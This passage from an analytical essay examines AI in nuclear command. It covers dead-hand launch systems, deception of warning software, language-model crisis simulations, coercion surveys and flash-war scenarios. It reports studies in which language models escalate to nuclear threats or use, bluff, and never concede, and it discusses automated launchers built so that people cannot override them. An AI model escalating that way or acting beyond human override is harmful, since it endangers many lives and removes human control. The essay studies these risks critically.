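A system that waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership does much better. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attack really destroys the South's leadership once in 1,000 years, and that the system wrongly concludes this has happened once in 10,000 years. Over 10,000 years, there would be ten real cases and one false one, so the chance that the system is right when it triggers is

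10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 0.91,

or about 91 percent. The real event is ten times rarer than in the example of launch on warning, but false triggers are 500 times rarer. False triggers can be so rare because nuclear explosions are hard to misread and the system has time to wait for more evidence.

This makes the case for delegation clearly stronger when nobody is left to decide than when there is too little time to decide. It doesn't make automatic launch safe. Even at 91 percent, about one launch in eleven would be a mistake. If the system transferred authority to officers instead, they would have a chance to catch the mistake.

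The low rate of false triggers also depends on the system's checks failing independently. Suppose the explosion sensors give a false report once in 100 years, and the links to the leadership are down 1 percent of the time. If these failures are unrelated, they will coincide and cause a false trigger once in 10,000 years. But an accidental explosion at a Southern weapons depot might set off the sensors and cut the cables to the capital, or a faulty software update might affect both sets of equipment. If some shared fault produced both signals once in 500 years, there would be 21 false triggers and ten real ones over 10,000 years. The chance that a trigger was real would fall from 91 percent to about 32 percent.

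Sabotage is even harder to include in the calculation, because an intruder doesn't act at random and could choose the worst moment for a false trigger. Another sensor would help only if the intruder couldn't reach it too.

### Training data and deception

Countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, so software can learn from many examples what a rocket looks like to an infrared sensor. It can't learn what a nuclear missile attack looks like in the same way, because none has ever happened. In the alarm of March 1980, the sensors correctly detected missile launches, but officers had to work out whether the launches were an attack. They could not have settled that with better missile recognition.

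Developers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but the software then learns the developers' assumptions. If nearly every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, the software may treat a small attack as a false alarm. That would have been correct in 1983, but it could be wrong if the North fired two missiles at the Southern capital to kill the leadership. And if the software reported an attack with 94 percent confidence, that number would be based on its accuracy in simulations, which might differ greatly from its accuracy in a real crisis.

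An opponent could exploit whatever the software had learned. If the North discovered that the South's system dismissed attacks by fewer than ten missiles, it could begin with nine. An officer who reasoned like Petrov might make the same mistake, but the North couldn't test attacks on him beforehand. If it stole the South's software, it could try millions of simulated attacks until it found one the software missed. It could also search for harmless signals that the software reported as missiles, and use them to cause confusion. A good record in ordinary tests wouldn't rule out such weaknesses, because the testers wouldn't have searched for them as hard as an enemy would.

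Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and training data, to guard against deception and unreliable software. This would extend the existing practice of comparing satellite data with radar data. Using two systems would help if a trick worked on only one of them, but would help less if both received the same corrupted sensor data or had learned from simulations based on the same ideas about how a war would start.

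### How much AI could reduce false alarms

Depp and Scharre also think AI could make nuclear war less likely by improving early warning, and the Petrov case partly supports this. Once engineers know that sunlight on clouds can look like a missile, they can collect examples and train software to tell the two apart. Software could also detect that two command posts were showing different numbers of missiles, as happened in June 1980.

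Suppose AI eliminated nine-tenths of the South's false alarms in the earlier example, so that one passed every check only once in 200 years. If the system still detected 99 percent of attacks, an alarm would be real about 66 percent of the time instead of 17 percent. This would greatly help a president, who would face fewer false warnings and could still question the next one. But a machine that launched on every alarm would still be wrong about one time in three. To be right 99 percent of the time, it could have no more than one false alarm in 10,000 years.

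The way software presents its findings could also cause or prevent mistakes. In an example from Depp and Scharre, an AI detects a missile being fuelled. If it reports "fueling", an analyst may look for more information, whereas "preparing to launch" is already a conclusion, and it might be wrong. They also ask whether officers should see the raw data behind an AI's recommendation. In June 1980, officers examined the raw sensor data and found that there were no missiles, so a system that showed only its conclusion would remove a check that has worked before.

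### Language models in simulated crises

Once an attack has been recognized, someone still has to choose a response. Researchers have been testing how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, make that choice. In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries and found that most of the models escalated, in rare cases to nuclear use. Two larger studies appeared in 2026.

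*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal and action didn't have to match, so a model could bluff. The models chose from written descriptions of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, the program replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one and told only that model that the change was an accident.

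In the other study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice on separate short scenarios written by experts in international relations. About half concerned escalation, and the rest arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

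| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| Size | 21 games, 329 turns, seven scenarios | 151 scenarios in 9,514 versions, five runs per model, 380,560 responses |
| What counted as nuclear use | At least one action in the game at or above the level of tactical nuclear use | A single answer recommending the use of nuclear force |
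| Rate of nuclear use | 95 percent of games | Under 2 percent of escalation answers for every model |
| Rate of nuclear threats | Strategic nuclear threats or higher in 76 percent of games | 8 to 22 percent of escalation answers, depending on the model |

Payne's 95 percent figure has attracted the most attention of these numbers, but it probably overstates how often a model detonated a nuclear weapon. His category of tactical use seems to include every higher step on the escalation ladder, and some of those steps are only threats. A model that jumped from conventional fighting to threatening a strategic strike would therefore count as having used nuclear weapons.

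Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program's random accidents escalated choices that were already extreme: a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

The difference between the two studies also comes partly from counting games in one and answers in the other. Suppose each model in a game had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon every turn. A game of 16 turns, about the average length in Payne's study, would include 32 decisions. If they were independent, the chance of at least one nuclear use would be

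1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48,

or nearly half. Real decisions in a game aren't independent, since each side reacts to the other, but low rates for single answers can still produce high rates for whole games. Payne's models were also trying to win, often in scenarios designed to put them under heavy pressure.

### Deadlines, wording and repeated questions

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that he can't completely separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because only particular scenarios had deadlines. The result is still troubling for anyone who wants machines to decide when time is short, since the model seemed restrained only when it had no deadline.

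None of the three models chose one of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing, though they sometimes reduced the violence. This could reflect how developers had trained the models, or a belief that any concession would ruin a state's reputation, as Payne suggests. The game's design may also have discouraged concessions, because every game ended with a winner.

Jensen and colleagues found that many answers changed when they asked the same question again with the options randomly reordered. The order should make no difference if a model's judgment is stable. All five runs produced the same answer for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. In 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. DeepSeek did this in 42 percent of its prompts and Gemini in 13 percent. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended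 using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of answers.

The wording affected some models more than others. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The share of answers choosing a nuclear threat or nuclear use rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT and for GLM, another Chinese model. The other five models showed no statistically significant change.

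Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. On average, they recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the variation may be reasonable. They tested the models only in English, and earlier work by Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

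### How people compare

No people played Payne's games or answered the benchmark's questions, so neither study shows whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons. The closest earlier comparison is a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, who gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models can be more aggressive, and note that the game contained no nuclear options.

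In the Korean experiment, a few participants without AI support ordered a first strike, but they made one decision at a time, so their launch rate can't be compared with the rate in Payne's games.

Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, which seems to make them very different from Payne's models. Payne suggests that leaders may hold back partly out of fear, which a model does not feel, or that they may never have faced enough pressure to use the weapons.

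### From chatbots to a system built for nuclear command

A system built for nuclear command could behave very differently from these chatbots. Its designers could remove the option of striking first, or limit the system to checking for explosions and lost contact. They could also train it on different material. Payne notes that general models were trained on much Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, which may help explain their choices.

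Designers could also reduce some of the inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues ran their models on a setting that lets answers vary between runs. A different setting would make a model more likely to repeat its answer, but it wouldn't make the answer right, and a small change in the wording might still alter it.

Software that reads radar or infrared data might not contain a language model. Neither study tested whether models could tell if a warning was real, so the results are almost no help in judging how well AI would have handled the alarms of 1979 or 1983.

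The studies are more relevant to staff who ask a general language model for advice during a crisis. Claude is already part of the Maven system, though the versions that armed forces use may have different instructions and tools from the ones researchers tested. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately. Until that happens, an officer who asks for options once can't know whether asking the same question again would produce a nuclear threat.

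## Whether automated nuclear threats deter or coerce

An automated nuclear launch system can influence an opponent without being used. Lowther and McGiffin hope that a president could discourage an attack just by announcing that the system they propose was in automatic mode. The same announcement could help a state that has just invaded its neighbour to keep other countries from intervening.

Political scientists use the word coercion for both deterrent and compellent threats. A deterrent threat is meant to stop another state from doing something, and a compellent threat is meant to make it do something, such as withdraw its troops. States can use either kind of threat for defence or conquest.

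### Why an opponent may doubt a nuclear threat

Suppose Northern troops have landed on the disputed island, and the North's president threatens to use a nuclear weapon if the South fires missiles at them. The South has nuclear-armed submarines that would survive any attack. If the South fires anyway, the North's president has to choose between losing some troops and starting a nuclear exchange that would probably destroy Northern cities. Losing the troops is far better, and the South's leaders can work that out, so they may fire despite the threat.

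A threat is credible if the target believes there is a real chance the other side will carry it out. Threats to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country are usually credible, but threats made to seize territory often aren't. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir in 1999, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change, but India fought back. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, cite this war as a standard example for scholars who think nuclear blackmail fails. They ask whether a machine could make such a threat work.

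### Giving up control in a game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window, because only the other driver can then prevent the crash.

The economist Thomas Schelling applied this idea to nuclear crises. A leader who would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still do things that make one more likely, such as putting missiles on high alert or giving launch authority to junior officers. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together, one of whom edges towards the cliff. But even with missiles on alert or launch authority delegated, a person still has to decide to launch, and the opponent may bet that this person will refuse. The prospect of suicide wouldn't stop software from launching, unless its designers had programmed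 it to take that into account.

The table shows how this changes the choice over the island.

| Who decides for the North | If the South holds back | If the South fires at the landing force |
|---|---|---|
| The president | The North keeps the island | The North loses its troops and probably doesn't launch |
| A machine | The North keeps the island | The machine launches, and both countries suffer a nuclear war |

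The machine helps the North only if the South knows about it before firing and believes that nobody will switch it off. If the North's president can switch it off, the South can expect him to do so at the last moment, and the threat is as doubtful as it was without the machine.

This requirement conflicts with safety, because a launcher that nobody can stop could also fire on a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses dead-hand systems as a case study of this problem, since the feature that makes the commitment believable also leaves little chance to override it. The case study also notes that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had one minute to overrule their system and chose to trust it. Operators may therefore not use an off switch even when they have one, so a machine with an off switch still poses some of the same threat.

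### The Estonia experiments

No state is publicly known to have used an automatic launcher to coerce another in a real crisis, so Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with surveys in Britain. They registered their predictions before collecting data.

Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin, still in power, publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and other European countries. He says he will launch at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

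In one version of the threat, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, he announces that Russia's AI systems will launch automatically if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is switched on.

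Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, which measured the threat's credibility, and the chance of an accidental nuclear launch. They also said how strongly they supported Britain joining in with missiles or strike aircraft, which measured whether the threat worked.

The first two studies used members of the public. Because a real system might include an override, Schwartz and Horowitz removed a sentence from the second study saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. They kept the softer wording for the third study, which used Members of Parliament (MPs). Since only 117 MPs took part, each read both versions.

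| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference (about 39 percent in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher with automation | Higher, but not statistically significant | Higher: support for crossing the line fell by about 9 points |
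| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 percent of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9 percent of those who read the other version. Between 42 and 47 percent still supported crossing it. Automation made no significant difference to how threatening people found Russia, or to their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected it to harden all three. They suggest that an explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, had already pushed these answers close to their limits.

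The result for the MPs is the most striking and the least certain. The nine-point difference amounts to a net shift of about ten of the 117 MPs. The p-value was about 0.02, so if automation made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. That p-value implies that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from just above zero to about 17 points.

### Why the results don't fit the theory neatly

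Schwartz and Horowitz call their evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The theory is that automation makes a launch seem more likely, which makes people more willing to back down. Only the first study found both effects to be significant. In the second, the public found the automated threat more credible but weren't significantly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they didn't find the threat more credible.

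Even in the first study, perceived credibility explains only part of automation's effect on willingness to back down. In an earlier draft, *Out of the Loop* (2025), credibility accounts for just over a quarter of that effect, so automation probably influenced willingness in other ways too.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the MPs' responses. An MP may have given the same best guess for both versions but felt much less sure of it for the machine, partly because nobody can reason with a computer, and so chosen the safer course. Or an MP may have thought that voters would more readily accept an unprecedented automatic system as an excuse for abandoning Estonia. Neither study's design could distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the machine influenced MPs more through domestic politics than through fear of a launch, and giving up control had little to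 do with the effect.

In the earlier draft, all participants first read a vaguer public warning from Putin that didn't mention nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved the MPs 0.39 points towards backing down, and automating it moved them another 0.18 points. A state could therefore get most of the shift on this scale by making its threat explicit, without building an automated system.

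Survey answers are also a poor substitute for decisions in a crisis. The participants had no advisers or allies to consult, no time to change their minds and nothing to lose. Most MPs would have no direct say in a nuclear crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that there is no historical record to study instead, and that leaders consider public opinion when they decide on war. They also cite a review of 162 experiments in which politicians and other elites mostly responded in the same direction as the public. The review gives some support for surveying the public in place of elites, but it compares only survey answers, so it can't show how a prime minister would act in a nuclear crisis.

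It is debatable whether Estonia was a hard or an easy test. Britain has promised to defend Estonia and has its own nuclear weapons, which should have made people less willing to yield. But Russia's history with Perimeter may have made an automatic Russian launcher unusually easy to imagine. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the test fair on balance.

### How a defensive system can support an invasion

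The usual argument for a dead hand is defensive, but the Estonian scenario needs much the same equipment. If the North has built a launcher that responds to nuclear explosions in its capital, its engineers can change it to respond to missiles fired at its troops on the island. The South would not see the change from outside until the North announced it.

Even if the North leaves the trigger unchanged, its president may take more risks in a conventional war, because he has less to fear from a strike on his bunker if he is confident that retaliation will follow his death. Whether the system calms or emboldens him might depend on whether he is motivated by fear or ambition.

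The commitment argument is weakest when the threat is to retaliate for a devastating attack, which is the easiest purpose to defend. If the South already expects nuclear retaliation for destroying the North's capital, a machine adds little credibility to that threat. It adds much more to a threat that no sane leader would carry out, such as starting a nuclear war to keep a captured island. The exception is a state that might lose its whole command in a first strike, because an opponent could reasonably doubt whether anyone would be left to retaliate. The British experiments don't cover that case, so they can't show whether a dead hand would deter a first strike.

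### Bluffing about a machine

A state that gains from having an automatic launcher can also gain from pretending to have one, without the danger of an accidental launch. In their essay *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz note that outsiders would find such a claim extremely hard to check because the software is secret. A pledge of human control is hard to check for much the same reason.

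A bluff may work even if the target thinks it is probably false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the South's leaders regard a nuclear war as fifty times as bad as losing the island, and that they are sure they could win the island back with missiles. Firing is worth the risk only if the chance of a nuclear response is below one in fifty, or 2 percent. They think the North's president would launch 1 percent of the time and a machine 90 percent of the time. If they believe there is just a 10 percent chance that the machine is real, the overall chance of a launch is

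0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099,

or about 10 percent, five times their limit.

Schwartz and Horowitz reach a similar conclusion, writing that a target might consider backing down if it saw a reasonable chance that the machine existed. But their experiments didn't test this, because in the scenario intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system existed. Participants who had only Putin's word might have answered quite differently.

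Others have good reason to doubt such a claim. Leaders rarely like giving up control, and if every aggressor can benefit from saying it has a machine, the claim alone is weak evidence that the machine exists. Schwartz and Horowitz think several things could make it more believable: rapid progress in AI, a leader who is losing a war and ready to gamble, or a dictator known to distrust his officers. Spies or intercepted messages might show whether the claim is true. A leader whose bluff failed would find it harder to convince anyone the next time.

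A real exchange in 2025 came close to such a threat. At the end of July, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev told President Trump to remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", according to a Reuters report carried by the Carnegie Endowment. Instead of backing down, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025). A few days later, the Kremlin played down the move and urged caution about nuclear rhetoric, as Shelton (2025) reported in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*. The exchange is only weak evidence against automated threats, because Medvedev set no red line, didn't claim that anyone had switched the system on, and no longer had the authority to activate it.

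### Two machines, or an attack on one

In the game of chicken, a driver who throws out the steering wheel wins only if the other driver can still swerve. Suppose the North's machine will launch if the South fires at the landing force, and the South has announced that its own machine will launch if Northern troops advance beyond the beach. A Northern patrol that takes a wrong turn could then start a nuclear war that neither president wants. Each side would also want to commit first, so both might switch on hastily tested systems in the opening hours of a crisis.

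In one of Payne's simulated crises, two copies of the model Claude played each other. Each had good reason to believe the other's threats, but neither gave way. They reached nuclear use on the fourth turn, and the game was over by the seventh, making it one of the fastest in the study. Claude isn't a head of state and the game had no automatic launcher, but it is a counterexample to the assumption that two believable threats cancel out.

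Nathan Orlando, a political scientist, makes a broader objection. According to RTVI's *Американский Think Tank*, a Russian-language summary of his article, he grants that certainty is a dead hand's main advantage. But he draws on Schelling and another early nuclear strategist, Bernard Brodie, to argue that deterrence also depends on time, communication and the chance to reconsider. A leader who has handed over the decision can no longer offer the opponent a last-minute way out.

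The South might also attack the system instead of giving in to the threat. By announcing the system, the North would tell the South which sensors and computers to target. In the war games run for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), many of the military officers, officials and academics who knew of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command exploited it during a crisis. According to the summary in *Out of the Loop*, 11 to 21 percent of the groups with that advantage launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. Disabling an automatic launcher would be risky because, as O'Brien warned, a system that keeps operating after losing its sensors might launch.

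Schwartz and Horowitz count the danger of hacking among the reasons not to build these systems. Their experiments involve only one machine, so they offer no evidence on how two would interact.

### What Schwartz and Horowitz advise

Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation to anyone. They call the effects they found, between 9 and 13 percentage points, meaningful but modest, and think the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation are too high for NATO countries to accept. They still want governments to prepare for an adversary that automates anyway. They say NATO should practise its response in war games and base it on how believable the threat is and how much the territory matters. Governments could also announce in advance that they will sanction any state found to be building an automatic launcher.

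They call stronger second-strike forces the surest protection, at least against automation for defensive purposes. Such forces do little in the Estonian case, where Russia already has a large arsenal and wants the machine for conquest. Some British MPs also backed away despite their country's submarines.

Their last proposal is a multilateral agreement banning automated launch, with each member also writing the ban into its domestic law. In November 2026, Russia, China and the United States were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The three countries' leaders issued a declaration on nuclear war in Shenzhen the following week, but it doesn't appear to include such a commitment.

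Schwartz and Horowitz concede that nobody may be able to verify such a ban. That matters less for coercion, because a threat works only if the target hears about it. A member that wanted to frighten its neighbours with an automatic launcher would have to announce that it was breaking the agreement, even if it was bluffing. A ban would be much weaker against a government that secretly built a dead hand to ensure retaliation rather than to threaten anyone.

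## Whether battlefield autonomy can start a strategic escalation

Even if every government kept AI out of nuclear command, armed forces could still automate the rest of a war. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) argues that limiting automation to tactical decisions will do little to contain its strategic effects. Defenders of tactical delegation usually assume instead that it is safe because a captain's missile battery has no connection to the president's nuclear codes. Singer is confident that no leader will let a machine launch nuclear weapons, but he also lists machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

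### When two sides' machines react to each other

Suppose the South programs its patrol drones to fire at any Northern drone that comes within two kilometres of a Southern ship. The North programs its drones to approach any ship that switches on a targeting radar, and to fire back if attacked. Both rules are defensive, and each side's engineers have tested their own rule, but not against the other side's, because the software is secret. A Southern frigate then switches on its targeting radar for a routine check. A Northern drone approaches, a Southern drone shoots it down, and other Northern drones return fire. The two countries are now fighting, although no commander on either side ordered an attack.

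How far such a fight grows depends on the size of each reply as well as its speed. Suppose each side's software replies within 30 seconds by sending twice as many drones as its opponent has just used, and commanders need four minutes to understand the situation and order a halt. That leaves time for eight replies. If the first attack involved one drone, the eighth reply involves

2⁸ = 256

drones, provided that the side has that many. If the software sends only as many drones as the opponent used, the eighth reply still involves one.

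*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines an extreme version in which leaders who want to look tough during negotiations program stricter red lines directly into their drone forces. One violation triggers a response that crosses a more serious red line, and so on until a global war kills almost everyone. The scenario assumes that governments have handed nearly all control of tens of millions of drones to AI, which no government has done.

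Even a much smaller force would be hard to supervise. *Automating the OODA loop* draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents in "tightly coupled" systems, where a failure in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. Complicated systems usually need people on the spot who can deal with surprises, while tightly coupled ones need fast central control. A large group of interacting drones needs both, but the captain near the fighting may see too little of it and headquarters may act too late.

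### The 2010 stock market crash

Writers often call this kind of escalation a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 percent of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour as trading programs reacted to one another's moves. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, takes the comparison from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also compares autonomous weapons to trading programs, and notes that a market crash costs only money.

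The crash is good evidence that programs can together produce a result that none of their owners wanted. But exchanges can pause trading and cancel trades, whereas nobody can pause both sides of a battle or undo the deaths. During the crash, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

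In other ways, war gives people more time than trading does. Trading programs can exchange orders in a fraction of a second, while drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of fuel and ammunition. The trading programs also had permission to sell, whereas no drone can order a nuclear strike. The analogy therefore gives more support to the idea of a very fast local battle than to that of a very fast nuclear war.

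### Conventional strikes on nuclear systems

A conventional strike can also alarm a nuclear-armed opponent by hitting something its nuclear forces need, such as a radar that watches for nuclear missiles. Suppose the South's targeting software ranks such a radar highly because the radar guides missiles towards Southern ships, and the South's database doesn't list its nuclear warning role. An officer approves the target after a quick look, and a drone destroys it. The North's president must then decide whether the South is defending its ships or preparing a nuclear first strike.

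The South's mistake didn't require an autonomous weapon. Like the strike on the school in Minab, it began with an incomplete record that the people approving targets didn't correct.

Missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads can cause similar confusion. Keating notes that Russia has fired one such missile, the Oreshnik, with conventional warheads at Ukrainian cities, and that China has dual-use missiles too. He also describes a hypothetical example from Stephen Herzog, a specialist in nuclear arms control. An American long-range missile with a conventional warhead fails to launch against a Chinese target, so software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is efficient, but Herzog thinks it could leave Chinese leaders seconds rather than minutes to judge whether the attack is nuclear.

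*Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) describes a fictional invasion of Taiwan in which this mechanism leads to nuclear use. Chinese drones too far away to contact their controllers cripple an American aircraft carrier on their own. The Pentagon responds by sending a bomber with conventional weapons to attack a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan, and its AI co-pilot works through a list of approved targets. The base also houses China's nuclear-armed submarines, so Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is trying to weaken their nuclear deterrent. They attack American bases in Japan and Guam, and set off a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii to disable electronics.

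The drones started this fight, but people in the Pentagon chose to bomb a nuclear submarine base. Better control of the drones might have prevented the war, and choosing a different target might have kept it conventional. According to *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025), experts are most troubled that decisions about nuclear and conventional targets are becoming harder to keep apart.

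### Automated self-defence and cyber response

A state can delegate the decision to start a war without intending to. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) gives two examples of how this might happen: encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, and automated responses to cyber attacks. In both cases, a government has authorized self-defence in advance, and a machine decides when to act on that authorization.

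Suppose malicious code is shutting down the South's power stations. Defensive software traces the code to computers in the North and disables them, as officials have authorized it to do. The same computers direct air traffic at a Northern airbase, and two aircraft collide. The North treats the deaths as an act of war, although the South's president never decided to attack anyone. It later turns out that hackers in a third country wrote the code and sent it through the North.

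Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation argued in 2020 that cyber defence moves too fast for people to stay in the loop. But speed is a much weaker reason to let software break into another country's network than to let it disconnect the South's own computers, because the South can protect itself before it knows who is responsible for an attack.

Naval blockades raise a similar problem. Keating describes a thought experiment that Horowitz published in 2019, in which President Kennedy programs a system to fire on any Soviet ship that tries to pass the American blockade of Cuba in 1962. The system might have convinced Soviet leaders that Kennedy was serious, but a navigation error or one disobedient captain could then have started a war. Human crews were dangerous too. The Soviet submarine B-59 had lost contact with Moscow, and its captain nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while American ships were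 dropping depth charges.

### From a collision to a nuclear decision in 85 minutes

Johnson also wrote a scenario, set in 2030, in which a minor collision escalates to a nuclear exchange. The events and times in the table come from his scenario, and the last two columns are an interpretation of them.

| Time | Event | What people had left to machines | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
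| 06:30 | A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel in Taiwan's waters and sinks it | Steering the Chinese vessel | The boat's crew, or a Chinese operator if one was watching |
| 06:50 | Bots and fake videos push the crisis past a threshold for action that Beijing had set beforehand | Spreading propaganda | Chinese leaders, by ignoring the threshold |
| 07:15 | Hackers attack American and Taiwanese networks, Chinese logistics software activates, and China's mobile nuclear launchers seem to move | Starting military supply operations | Chinese commanders |
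| 07:20–07:25 | American software reports a serious threat and recommends a show of force; the White House approves a flight by an autonomous bomber | Interpreting Chinese movements and flying the bomber | The US president |
| 07:35–07:50 | Chinese software warns of an American attack and recommends striking first; leaders approve a conventional attack on American forces in the Pacific | Interpreting American messages and planning the attack | Chinese leaders |
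| 07:55 | American software reports the coming attack and recommends a limited nuclear response; a nuclear exchange follows | Assessing the attack and proposing a response | The US president, and Chinese leaders before they replied |

In this story, leaders approve the bomber flight, the conventional attack and the nuclear exchange. They approve the first two within five minutes of the software's recommendation. Johnson specifies that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. The uncrewed vessel is involved only in the first incident, and most of the escalation comes from leaders acting hastily on the software's advice. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) similarly worry that current AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and speed up escalation.

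The last step is the least convincing, because the president would have to approve nuclear use in response to a conventional attack on distant bases while the United States still had nuclear submarines at sea and could wait. Johnson uses the scenario to challenge the idea that a nuclear stalemate keeps small conflicts from escalating, and he doesn't present it as a prediction.

### War games and real clashes

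The most relevant game comes from RAND, a US research organization, which described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). China faced the United States, Japan and South Korea in a future where all of them had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation summarizes what happened:

1. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed.
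2. China began a submarine campaign against shipping, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
3. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft.
4. Japan and the United States sank a Chinese submarine with a crew on board, causing the first deaths.
5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which suffered some damage and casualties and withdrew out of range.

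China declared victory and the game ended without any use of nuclear weapons, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had caused inadvertent escalation. Yuna Wong, who led the research, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the machines escalated in ways people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". However, the Foundation's summary points more clearly to misunderstanding than to speed as the cause. The American side couldn't interpret an odd move by an AI, and the decision to sink the submarine came only after several earlier losses.

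Keating took part in a more recent game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. His group played senior advisers to President Xi during a crisis over Taiwan and had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of a whole fleet. The system had been 95 percent accurate in tests. The players switched it on but required a person to approve any shot. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American soldiers, bringing the two countries close to war. The organizers had written the malfunction into the script, so the game is not evidence of the likelihood of such a failure. The players' choices are more informative, since every group insisted on human approval no matter how serious the crisis became.

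These are a handful of games with invented technology. An article in War on the Rocks argues that when people play a war game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how they reach their decisions. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) used a war game to examine how well autonomous vehicles would perform in small ground battles, so it provides little evidence about whether a war would spread.

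There is even less evidence from real wars. Armed forces have used AI mainly against much weaker opponents or, in Ukraine's case, to hold off a larger one. Keating thinks the brief war between India and Pakistan in 2025 was probably the first between nuclear-armed rivals in which both sides used AI-assisted weapons. False reports on social media pushed both towards more aggressive positions, but the war ended without either side using nuclear weapons. No well-known clash between states has started with their autonomous weapons attacking each other without orders.

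### Why a clash between drones might stay small

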